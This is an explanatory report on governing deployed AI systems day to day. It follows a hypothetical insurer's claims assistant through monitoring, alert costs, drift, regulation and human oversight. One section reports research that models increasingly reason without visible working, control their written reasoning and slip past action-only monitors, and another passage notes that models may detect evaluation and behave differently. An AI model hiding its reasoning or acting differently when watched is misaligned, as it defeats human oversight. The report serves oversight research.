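# Making AI governance work in practice: monitoring, accountability and review, and the research they still need

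## What it means to govern an AI system from day to day

Organisations use AI systems to screen job applications, read medical scans, answer customers and settle insurance claims. Operational governance is the recurring work of watching such a system while it runs, making and carrying out decisions about it, including what to do when it goes wrong, and answering for what it did. This work takes place in alert queues, weekly meetings, change requests and complaint files, and continues for as long as the system stays in use.

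Operational governance happens inside the provider, which builds or supplies an AI model or system, and the deployer, which puts it to use. It is narrower than "AI governance", which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines as the processes and structures through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI. The wider field also includes legislatures, regulators and international bodies. Operational governance is hardest when the system is complex, meaning that models, data, software tools and people interact, the parts come from several suppliers, and the system's behaviour varies and changes over time.

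### Principles, laws and safeguards

Operational governance settles the practical details that principles and laws usually leave open. A principle such as fairness gives an organisation an aim, but does not specify who compares refusal rates between groups of customers, how often, or how large a gap obliges that person to act. The law can require that a competent person oversee a system, and fine an organisation that appoints nobody, but it rarely specifies how many cases that person sees in a day or whether they may stop the system at night without calling a director. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* that a requirement nobody can check will not protect people effectively. Someone must also be responsible for doing the checking.

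Governance is harder to distinguish from a technical safeguard. A safeguard is a feature of the model or software that works without anyone making a decision at the time, such as training that makes a model refuse certain requests, or a filter on its answers. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, describes a filter that calculates what share of the statements in a model's answer are supported by a trusted reference document. If three out of four are supported, the score is 0.75, and with a threshold of 0.85, the software flags the answer and sends it to a person. The scoring is a safeguard, while governance includes choosing the threshold, recording the reasons for it, reading the flagged answers and adjusting the threshold when the filter misses too many bad ones. A higher threshold catches more errors but gives reviewers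 more false alarms, and the software can't decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each error caught.

### An insurer and its claims assistant

A hypothetical insurer handles 100,000 claims a month with an AI assistant. The insurer is the deployer. The assistant runs on a language model that another company, the provider, hosts and maintains. Three agents divide the work, each a program that uses the model to carry out tasks with some independence. The intake agent reads the form, the photographs and the invoices. The assessment agent works out whether the policy covers the loss and for how much. The payment agent sends the money or the refusal. A human claims handler can step in before either goes out.

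The assistant makes a serious error on about 100 claims a month, such as refusing a valid claim or paying several times too much. That is one claim in a thousand, or roughly three a day. The insurer does not know this figure. If its staff checked 1,000 random claims perfectly, they would find one serious error on average, and would have a 37 per cent chance of finding none.

Then one night the provider replaces the model with a newer version, but the assistant looks the same to the insurer's staff the next morning.

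### The governance cycle

Governing the assistant through this change means repeating a cycle: detect a problem, judge it, decide, act, record, learn. Suppose that two weeks after the replacement a team leader sees that the assistant now refuses 12 per cent of water-damage claims, up from 8. She can see this only because someone was counting refusals by type of claim before the change. She then has to judge whether the increase is a problem.

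Judging whether the higher refusal rate is correct takes longer. A storm may have brought in flood claims that the policy excludes. The new model may be correctly applying an exclusion that the old one overlooked, or it may be misreading plumbers' invoices. To find out, an experienced handler rereads a batch of refused claims against the policy wording and counts the wrong refusals. Her answers serve as ground truth, the correct answers against which people can check the system's output, and producing them takes hours of skilled time.

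Someone with the authority to do so then decides. The insurer could carry on, send every water-damage refusal to a person, ask the provider for the old model back, or switch the assistant off. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, offer a rule for this step. An organisation should take a decision D only if

Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

where Conf(D | E) is the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the evidence E justifies the decision, and τ(D) is a threshold that the organisation sets in advance, according to what is at stake and which mistake would be worse. The paper prescribes no single way of computing the confidence, so for now the rule is more a discipline than a calculation. It is still a useful one, because letting the new model carry on is a decision as well. An insurer that demands near-certainty before it pauses the assistant, and no evidence at all before it lets a new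 model run, has in effect decided that wrongful refusals matter less than delay.

To act on the decision, an engineer changes the routing, and somebody checks that the refusals reach a handler's screen. The claimants whom the assistant wrongly refused in the meantime also need a letter and their money.

Recording is fifth in the list but has to start first. The insurer needs a trace of each claim, meaning a step-by-step record of the inputs, outputs, tool calls and settings, including the model version. It also needs a note of who decided what, and why. Srivastava and Sah observe that most organisations put AI systems into use without collecting the data they will need to answer later questions, and that the evidence can't be recovered by the time someone asks. The final step, learning, changes how the next round is done. The insurer might add a notice period for model changes to its contract,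 or keep a fixed set of old claims to test each new version before using it on live ones.

Different teams are usually responsible for different steps of this cycle. Srivastava and Sah describe risk teams that build monitoring dashboards, engineering teams that track technical performance and business teams that measure adoption and value, all looking at the same system, though no one has all the evidence. They offer this as a general description, without survey data. At the insurer, for example, the engineers might see normal response times while the complaints team sees more letters and the finance team sees lower payouts, which it may well count as a success for the new model.

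### What strains the cycle

The judging step is harder when a system has many components and suppliers, because an error could have begun in any of them. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that integrators often work between a model's provider and its deployer, building the prompts, document search and interfaces around the model. A wrongful refusal may begin with an intake agent that misread a date, an assessment agent that applied the wrong clause to the right date, or a handler who approved the decision too quickly. If the three agents shared the insurer's 100 monthly errors equally, each would err about once in 3,000 claims, too rarely for anyone to notice by watching one agent. The insurer also cannot see inside the provider's model.

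Language models can also give different outputs for the same input, because they usually pick each fragment of text at random from a probability distribution. An engineer who reruns a disputed claim may get the right answer and close the ticket. If the assistant gets that claim wrong one time in ten, a single rerun will look fine 90 per cent of the time, and ten reruns will all look fine 35 per cent of the time. Repeated runs can also be used to test whether a model's answers are reliable. In a worked example from the same review, ten answers to one clinical question fall by meaning into groups of seven, two and one, a spread that suggests the model may be making things up. This method misses errors that the model makes consistently, because ten identical wrong refusals look like confidence.

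Evidence about an AI system goes out of date because the system changes often. Providers update a model's weights, safety layers and standing instructions after release, and deployers change the documents and prompts they give it, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running the following week. Everything the insurer had learned about the assistant's accuracy before the replacement applied to a model that no longer handles its claims. Repairs also change a system. In 2023, Shen and colleagues found some methods for correcting a model in use without retraining it from scratch, but they listed correcting systems with many interacting parts as unfinished work.

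Some effects appear late, or in places where the organisation is not looking. A family whose claim the assistant refused may complain after two months, go to an ombudsman after eight, or give up and never appear in the insurer's complaint figures. This makes it hard to know what records to keep. Shen and colleagues ask what an organisation should log today so that it can later check whether a system treated some group unfairly, when nobody had thought of that group at the time. Storing everything is not an easy solution, because claim files are full of medical and financial details.

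### Evidence of existence, of operation and of effect

An organisation's claim that it monitors or reviews a system can rest on three kinds of evidence. Evidence of existence shows that a mechanism is in place, evidence of operation shows that people carry it out as intended, and evidence of effect shows that it reduces harm.

Suppose the insurer sets up an alert that sends an email whenever the refusal rate jumps. The insurer can show a visitor the settings page, the written procedure and the mailbox. But the employee who read that mailbox left in March and nobody has opened it since, so although the alert exists, it is not operating and cannot be preventing anything.

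If a diligent new reader answered every message in the mailbox within an hour, the alert would be operating and there would be records to prove it, but the number of misjudged claims might still not fall. Overpayments don't change the refusal rate, and if wrongful refusals rise while justified ones drop by the same amount, the rate stays flat and no email goes out. To show that the alert has an effect, the insurer would have to compare the number of misjudged claims with and without it.

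Srivastava and Sah come close to this distinction with an example of two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94 per cent accuracy. Hospital A randomised its rollout, so it can compare results with and without the model. It also logs every time a clinician overrules the model, watches for drift (a change over time in a system's inputs, users or performance) and keeps records that an outsider can verify. Hospital B let clinicians use the model where they found it helpful, and has only the accuracy figure. In their view, only Hospital A can defend a confident decision to deploy the model.

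The hospitals are hypothetical, and the randomised comparison at Hospital A measures how the diagnostic model affects patients, not how the override log or the drift monitoring affects them. A hospital could know that its AI system helps patients without knowing whether its governance of that system has ever prevented an error. This is difficult to find out because the errors that governance prevents never happen.

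### What the main rules ask for, and from when

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems; the European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Providers must design these systems for human oversight, monitor them once they are in use and report serious incidents. Deployers must monitor how the systems run and assign competent people to oversee them. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard, covers managing AI across an organisation through assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and continual improvement. An outside body can certify that an organisation conforms to it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers of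 the most powerful "frontier" models. According to the law firm Davis Polk, both laws require large developers to publish frameworks explaining their approach to catastrophic risk, and both require reports of critical safety incidents.

As of December 2026, the EU's high-risk duties do not yet apply. Most of them were due on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force and postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses that Annex III of the Act lists, in areas such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators blamed late technical standards and late national authorities. On the standards they had a point: according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI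 Act* (2025), the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. (The review by Chaturvedi and colleagues still gives the old date.)

The postponement clearly covers the duties on human oversight, but its effect on monitoring and incident reporting is less clear. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay is limited to Chapter III of the Act, and those two duties are in a later chapter. But they apply to high-risk systems, which Chapter III defines, so before December 2027 there are probably no systems for them to apply to. The amending EU regulation also drops the plan for a harmonised template for monitoring plans and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Other parts of the Act already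 apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* dates the first prohibitions from February 2025, the duties on providers of general-purpose models from August 2025 and the transparency rules from August 2026.

The insurer's position is less clear. The 2024 text of Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not claims handling, so the assistant may fall outside the high-risk class. If it falls inside and was in use before December 2027, the duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model could well be such a change, and the insurer's compliance date would then depend on its supplier's release schedule.

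California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois now has a frontier AI law too (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). As of September, Congress had not enacted a comprehensive framework (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). The insurer does not develop frontier models, so these state laws would affect it only through its provider.

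These texts mostly require a plan, a named person, a published framework or a filed report. An inspector can check for these, but they are only evidence that governance measures exist and, at best, that they are in operation.

### How the research agenda took shape

Early research agendas on AI governance had little to do with daily practice. Reuel and colleagues describe Allan Dafoe's 2018 agenda as mainly about social and political questions, such as job losses, inequality, shifts in national power and races between developers. In more practical work, Shen and colleagues took two checklists for public bodies that buy or use AI, one from the Canadian government and one from the World Economic Forum, and asked which of the technical requirements an expert could verify. They found that monitoring was fairly easy once someone had chosen what to measure. It was much less clear how to watch many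 measures at once without overwhelming engineers with false alarms, or how to tell which changes matter. For example, newer cars may differ from older ones in both acceleration and colour, but the difference in acceleration is the one that matters for a self-driving system. The study assumed that qualified experts were available to do the reviewing.

In 2024 Reuel, Bucknall and more than thirty co-authors catalogued the open technical problems behind such questions in a grid. One side lists what governance must be able to do: assess systems, gain access to them, verify claims about them, secure them, monitor the wider field, and "operationalise", which means turning principles, laws and goals into concrete procedures and standards. The other side lists what these abilities apply to: data, computing power, models and deployment. Operationalisation is the part closest to daily governance, and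 it has two entries: translating goals into policies and requirements, and correcting systems already in use. The catalogue is deliberately limited to technical problems, so it does not cover who reads the alert or whether that person may stop the system. Its authors wrote that solving every problem in it would not solve AI governance, and that many governance problems may depend mostly on non-technical solutions.

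For their 2026 review, Chaturvedi and colleagues searched five databases for work from January 2022 to March 2026, found 4,512 records and kept 122 studies. Many of these invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule the system. The technical studies measure bias and invented facts, but the governance studies do not measure oversight or redress. Researchers argue that most mechanisms should help but do not test whether they do. The review covers only applications of language models, so it may miss better evidence from older kinds of AI. Still, an insurer could not look up how many of its 100 monthly errors a given mechanism would prevent.

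## Monitoring a system in use

The insurer's assistant makes about 100 serious errors a month, which the insurer could discover through monitoring. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a system and its immediate surroundings after it has gone into use. Examples include charting refusal rates, using a filter to score each letter before it goes out, and having a handler reread fifty old claims every Friday. The term doesn't cover measuring AI's effect on the insurance industry as a whole.

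Before launch, testers choose the cases, usually know the right answers and can run the same case again. Once the assistant is live, it handles whatever claims people send in, and the right answer becomes known late or not at all. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* why testing cannot replace monitoring. Controlled tests miss much of how people use a system, and the same input can produce different outputs. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

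An audit is an examination against stated criteria by someone independent of those who built or run the system. The insurer's own staff are monitoring when they count wrongful refusals each month, while an outside firm that checks whether they counted properly is auditing. Practitioners do not always distinguish the two so clearly, and one participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report asked what the difference was.

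### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues wrote their report, NIST AI 800-4, at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and NIST published it in March 2026. They first drafted a set of monitoring categories from 23 papers, with some help from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, for 33 specialists from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants in NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216 people, although the report gives a total of over 250. They then extended their reading to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop comments into six categories. The last column below applies each category to the insurer.

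| Category | Question | What the insurer could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refusals that a handler would reverse on rereading |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times and failed calls to the provider's model |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | How many claimants ring to ask what their letter means |
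| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to open other people's claim files |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and policies? | Refusals sent without the reasons that the rules require |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether wrongful refusals fall mostly on one group or region |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors.

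The participants asked who should monitor a system and who can act if monitoring finds a problem, but they left both of these basic questions open. In the insurer's case, the provider can inspect the model but never learns which claims were valid, while the insurer sees the claims and complaints but cannot inspect the model. Sharing information would help both, but activity logs may contain personal data that neither company can lawfully pass on without consent.

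They were also unsure what to monitor. They asked whether existing measures are good enough, whether riskier uses need more of them, and when an AI feature inside an ordinary product is too minor to monitor. They asked whether checks should follow a schedule or respond to particular events, and one wondered whether "continuous" monitoring literally means continuous. They also asked what purpose monitoring serves within overall risk management, which measures carry over from pre-launch testing, and how to combine automated checks with human ones.

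All this is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not show how well any monitoring method works, which Rao and colleagues did not set out to measure.

### Layers of monitoring

Providers usually combine fast, shallow checks with slow, thorough ones, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes. Programs called classifiers screen inputs and outputs in real time, sorting them into acceptable and unacceptable. Whatever they flag goes to a slower analysis that uses more computing power. Other monitors periodically search stored logs for failures that the classifiers can't detect. Users and other affected people report problems that the software has missed.

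The insurer could copy this. In the second before a refusal letter goes out, a classifier could check that the clause the letter cites exists in the claimant's policy. If something looks wrong, a second language model could spend several minutes rereading the whole file. Once a month, an analyst could compare refusals across types of claim and notice that one plumbing firm's invoices nearly always lead to a refusal, which nobody would see in a single file. Claimants could also catch factual errors, such as the intake agent misreading the date a pipe burst.

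These layers only partly back each other up. The second model receives only what the classifier flagged, so it can dismiss false alarms but cannot catch a bad refusal that the classifier missed. The monthly analysis could catch it, but by then the letter is three weeks old. Complaints come only from people who know they have lost something. A claimant who received twice the right amount has little reason to write in, and participants in the NIST workshops expected automated feedback requests to draw answers mainly from unhappy users. Some harms are too diffuse for either the provider or the deployer to detect, and Sidhu and colleagues think detecting these depends entirely on reports from the people affected.

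At Microsoft, automated monitoring left many generative AI incidents for people to report. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed the company's incident tickets from June 2020 to February 2024, including hundreds of thousands about generative AI services such as Azure OpenAI, through which customers use GPT models. Engineers and customers raised 38.3 per cent of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7 per cent of those in Microsoft's other cloud services. Monitors raised the rest. False alarms made up 11.0 per cent of the incidents raised by the generative AI monitors, compared with 3.8 per cent for monitors of the other services.

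Part of the explanation is that the services were new, with 45.9 per cent still in development or preview. Many of their monitors had been adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors raised, compared with 74 for other services. One monitor that Chen and colleagues describe raises an incident when more than 4 per cent of calls fail within an hour. A monitor like this would not detect a fluent but wrong answer, because the call itself has not failed.

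When the researchers sorted the severe generative AI incidents by hand, 49.8 per cent were slow or degraded service, 35.7 per cent were failed deployments and only 14.5 per cent were invalid output. They add that users often reported the invalid output, so people may well find more than 38.3 per cent of the errors that would worry an insurer. Relying on people also takes longer. Staff had to pass 14.3 per cent of the human-raised incidents from one team to another, compared with 9.3 per cent of the monitor-raised ones. Overall, generative AI incidents took about 70 per cent longer to bring under control than others.

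Chen and colleagues treat the incidents that people raised as alarms the monitors missed. That is a fair reading, but 38.3 per cent is not a miss rate. It leaves out incidents that neither a person nor a monitor noticed, because those have no ticket, and it may include some that a person noticed before the monitor could.

### What the alerts cost

Suppose the insurer buys a monitor that catches 90 per cent of bad claims and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the others. Of the month's 100,000 claims, 100 contain a serious error, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 2 per cent of the remaining 99,900, which is 1,998. The handlers receive 2,088 alerts, of which 4.3 per cent are real. In general,

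share of alerts that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of claims that are bad (0.001), r is the share of bad claims that the monitor catches (0.9) and f is the share of good claims that it wrongly flags (0.02). When p is this small, f largely determines the result. Microsoft's monitors could keep false alarms down to 11 per cent because they watch for something easier, a fault that spoils many calls at once.

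At ten minutes an alert, the handlers need 348 hours a month, which is more than two people working full time. Finding each real error takes just under four hours. That figure assumes handlers recognise every real error, which is optimistic when they may have just dismissed twenty false alarms.

The insurer could set a stricter threshold. Suppose the monitor then catches 70 bad claims and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of the good ones. That makes about 270 alerts and 45 hours of work, but 30 errors get through instead of 10. The looser setting would find 20 more errors but take about 303 more hours, or about 15 hours for each extra error. Whether that is worth the time depends on whether a typical error is a small overpayment or leaves a family with a flooded house unable to pay for repairs.

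Another option is to have a second model check the alerts before a person sees them. If it keeps 95 per cent of the real alerts and dismisses 90 per cent of the false ones, about 285 alerts remain, 30 per cent of them real, and the insurer misses only four or five more errors. This estimate assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If the second check runs on the same language model as the assistant, both may misread the same invoice in the same way.

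### What a clean sample proves

Alerts don't cover errors that the monitor missed, so someone also has to check claims picked at random, including claims that look fine. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So if n checks find no errors, we can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

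If handlers check 3,000 random claims and find nothing wrong, they can conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000. The checks would take 500 hours, and there could still be nearly 100 serious errors a month. To show that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, handlers would need to check 30,000 claims and find nothing wrong.

The rule also assumes that the checker spots every error and that the system stays the same. At 600 checks a month, a sample of 3,000 takes five months to collect. If the provider replaces the model in the third month, the insurer has two smaller samples from different systems. Checking high-value refusals more often than low-value ones would find serious errors faster, but the analyst must correct for the uneven sampling before estimating the overall error rate.

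### Drift, and answers that arrive late

A system's accuracy can also change while its software stays the same. The usual way to detect this drift is to compare recent data with data from an earlier reference period and raise an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes three types of drift. Let X be what the insurer can see in a claim, and Y the right decision about it.

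- In covariate drift, P(X) changes. A storm brings in more flood claims than usual, though the right decision on any given claim is the same as before.
- In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes. A court rules that an exclusion does not cover slow leaks, so a claim that the insurer could properly refuse in May is one it must pay in June.
- In a prior probability shift, P(Y) changes. The overall share of claims that deserve refusal goes up or down.

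Covariate drift is a change in the claims themselves, so staff can detect it without knowing the right decisions. They cannot detect pure concept drift this way, because the claims look the same. The overnight replacement of the insurer's model fits none of the three types, since neither the claims nor the right decisions changed. Staff can test for such a replacement more directly by rerunning a fixed set of old claims.

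Thresholds can be misleading too. Financial firms often use the Population Stability Index, which sorts cases into groups and adds up, over all the groups,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By convention, an index above 0.2 counts as a significant shift. When the insurer's refusal rate for water-damage claims rose from 8 to 12 per cent, the index for the two groups "refused" and "paid" would have been about 0.018, less than a tenth of the threshold. Solozobov notes that such rules of thumb have no theoretical basis and no known error rates.

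A test based on the number of claims would work better here, and it also shows why it is hard to choose how often to check. Suppose the insurer gets 2,000 water-damage claims a month. At the old rate it would expect 160 refusals, with a standard deviation of about 12, so 240 refusals would be clearly unusual. On a single day it gets about 67 claims and expects five refusals, with a standard deviation of about two, so eight would not be unusual. Daily checks therefore give earlier warning only of large changes. They also make false alarms more likely, although Solozobov points to newer statistical methods whose guarantees hold however often someone checks.

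An alarm does not show whether the change is harmful. The storm's flood claims would trigger a drift detector even if the assistant handled them all correctly. To know whether accuracy has fallen, the insurer needs ground truth, which in many fields arrives slowly. Card companies learn which payments were fraudulent days or weeks later, when customers report them. Solozobov puts the delay at months to years for insurance claims and years for some clinical predictions.

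In the meantime, organisations can use proxies, which are measurements that may change when accuracy changes. Solozobov lists seven kinds. The first three are shifts in a model's scores, shifts in its inputs and changes in how uncertain the model is. The fourth is how often a second model disagrees with it, and the fifth is operational signs, which at the insurer might include the number of decisions that handlers reverse. The last two are forecasts of final outcomes from the results available so far, and automated stand-ins for the correct answer.

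Some proxies estimate accuracy itself. Confidence-based performance estimation, a method from the open-source tool NannyML, assumes that the model is calibrated, so that decisions made with 95 per cent confidence are right 95 per cent of the time. A thousand such decisions should then contain about 50 errors, an estimate that doesn't require anyone to check the decisions. But concept drift damages the calibration. After the court ruling, the assistant would go on refusing slow-leak claims with 95 per cent confidence, and its estimated accuracy would stay high while its actual accuracy fell.

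Solozobov tested three of the seven kinds on a public set of about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial drift and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. A combination of proxies detected covariate drift and mixed drift every time but, as the theory predicts, never detected concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. He also scored how adequate the available evidence was for making decisions, based on its completeness, freshness, reliability and representativeness. After 60 days the score was 0.418 without drift and 0.242 with concept drift, so the evidence lost its value fastest in the case that the proxies could not detect. Because the test used one dataset and artificial drift, the perfect detection rate is probably a best case. The failure to detect concept drift is more general, because no method that uses only inputs can detect a change that doesn't affect them.

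The insurer can get some ground truth earlier than a card company can, by having a handler reread claims, as long as the handler applies the current law. Some of those claims should be chosen at random, because no drift alarm will flag the problems that develop slowly.

### Privacy and detail

To find out why the assistant refused a claim, a handler needs the photographs, the invoices and perhaps a doctor's letter. These records could harm the claimant if they leak or if too many people can open them. Removing names gives only partial protection. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from research on AI agents that timestamps and activity details can be enough to identify a user.

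One way to monitor a system in use is aggregated analysis, in which software processes the individual records and staff see only patterns that run across many of them. Anthropic's Clio tool does this for conversations with the company's models. Its developers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. They also caution that Clio cannot establish what a user intended, and that its findings may not apply to other AI systems.

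This trade-off makes rare errors the hardest to detect. Suppose the insurer's tool reports a pattern only if at least 50 claimants share it. If the 100 monthly errors have twenty different causes, each produces about five errors a month, and none would appear in a report for about ten months. The reports also don't identify which claimants are owed refunds. Some monitoring tools therefore keep detailed records within one organisation and protect them with other privacy safeguards. The insurer could use aggregated reports for routine monitoring and let a few named people open individual files when something looks wrong. That still wouldn't help when the insurer and the provider need to compare logs.

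### Written reasoning and internal activity

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can read this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading the reasoning could work far better than watching only actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, rated most leading models of the time "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A company could replace a model with a smaller one that reasons at greater length and get the same ability and better monitoring, but it would pay more for computing.

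The outlook for this source got worse during 2026. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to oversee. It came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release. By December AISI had test results, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the researchers had anticipated.

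According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model managed problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at controlling what their written reasoning contained when testers told them to, though AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. In simulated tests, a monitor with access only to models' actions missed more misbehaviour by recent models than by earlier ones. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning.

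OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase its control over what it writes. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easily a model can be monitored through its written reasoning, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way.

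For the insurer, applying an exclusion clause to a plumber's invoice is probably closer to a six-minute problem than a forty-minute one. The assessment agent may be able to solve it without writing anything down, and the explanation it writes may leave out what decided the case. A handler can use that explanation as a lead, but should check the refusal against the policy.

If a model's reasoning no longer appears in its text, monitors could inspect its internal computations instead. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes how an Anthropic team that had long aimed to fully understand neural networks now gives more weight to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the concern that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems. The team wants monitors that inspect activations, the numbers a model computes internally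 as it works. Lindsey describes improving, evaluating and deploying these monitors as increasingly urgent.

The insurer could not run even a reliable monitor of internal activity itself, because the model runs on the provider's machines. It could only ask the provider to run one and report the results. As these methods replace reading text, providers will do more of the monitoring, and deployers will have to accept more of it without being able to check it.

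### What nobody has measured

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood effects and limits. The most basic unknown is the miss rate in live use, which is the share of a system's serious errors that its monitors fail to flag. The insurer's example assumed a miss rate of 10 per cent. To measure it, handlers would have to search the 97,912 unflagged claims for the 10 with serious errors. Finding one would take about 9,800 random checks on average, which is some 1,600 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. An organisation might therefore report how many alerts it closed instead.

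How often to check is also unknown. Suppose the rise in refusals from 8 to 12 per cent consists entirely of wrongful ones, 80 a month, and that any check would reveal the problem. With monthly checks, the problem would run for 15 days on average and produce about 40 wrongful refusals. With weekly checks, it would produce about nine. To weigh those refusals against the cost of checking, the insurer would need to know how often such problems begin and how quickly the errors build up. Researchers should measure how many people are harmed between the start of a problem and its detection, at different checking intervals, in systems in real use.

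The cost per harm found is also missing. Participants in the NIST workshops suggested that some organisations avoid monitoring because of its cost, but an organisation can't judge that cost without also counting the harms that monitoring finds. The insurer's figure of four hours per error excludes computing, the engineers who maintain the monitor and the time spent on random checks. A useful figure would be the full cost divided by the number of errors corrected in time to help. If a handler reads an alert three weeks after the refusal letter went out, the insurer has found an error, but the family may already have borrowed the money for the repairs.

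## Human approval and intervention

An alert has no effect until someone acts on it, and at the insurer that person is usually a claims handler. Laws and company policies often make such a person the last safeguard, on the reasoning that a competent human will catch the software's mistakes.

Human oversight is the assigned task of monitoring a system's operation and intervening when a risk requires it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework around these two activities. The overseer gathers evidence about what the system is doing and, if necessary, corrects an output, halts the process, passes the case to someone else or has the system changed. Under this framework, oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which Langer, Lazar and Baum quote, sets a similar aim for oversight, to "prevent or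 minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights".

Gaube and colleagues divide this work into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, a handler overrides a single refusal before the letter goes out. In the systemic layer, an analyst or developer studies results over days or weeks and changes the system to prevent future errors. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces laws and contracts, for example by requiring the insurer to correct an assistant that omits the reasons for its refusals. One person may work in several layers, as when a handler corrects a refusal and reports that similar ones keep appearing.

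### Approving, stepping in and supervising

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop" as the field's usual terms for human oversight of a system. A handler in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A handler on the loop lets the assistant send its own letters and steps in on exceptions. A manager over the loop sets the assistant's objectives and reviews its overall results without looking at individual claims.

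Approving all 100,000 claims at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours a month, or more than 100 people working full time. This approach seems safest because a person has the chance to stop any error in time. Stepping in only on exceptions takes much less time, but the handler sees only flagged claims. The manager may notice that water-damage refusals have jumped, but only after the letters have gone out.

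Oversight can also start before the system does anything. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents at work. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the code afterwards. They wanted oversight to be efficient rather than perfect, and one shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. All 17 used agents regularly, so less experienced people probably find overseeing them harder.

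### What a human check assumes

For a human check to stop a harmful error, five things have to be true:

1. The person sees the relevant facts.
2. The person can recognise an error in them.
3. The person has enough time.
4. The person has the authority to stop the system.
5. The person uses that authority.

Gaube and colleagues set out similar preconditions. They build on the point in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) that an overseer needs both an understanding of the situation and real influence over it. A failure at any step lets the error through. If each of the five steps worked for nine in ten of the errors that reached it, the handlers would stop 59 per cent of errors (0.9⁵). At eight in ten, they would stop 33 per cent.

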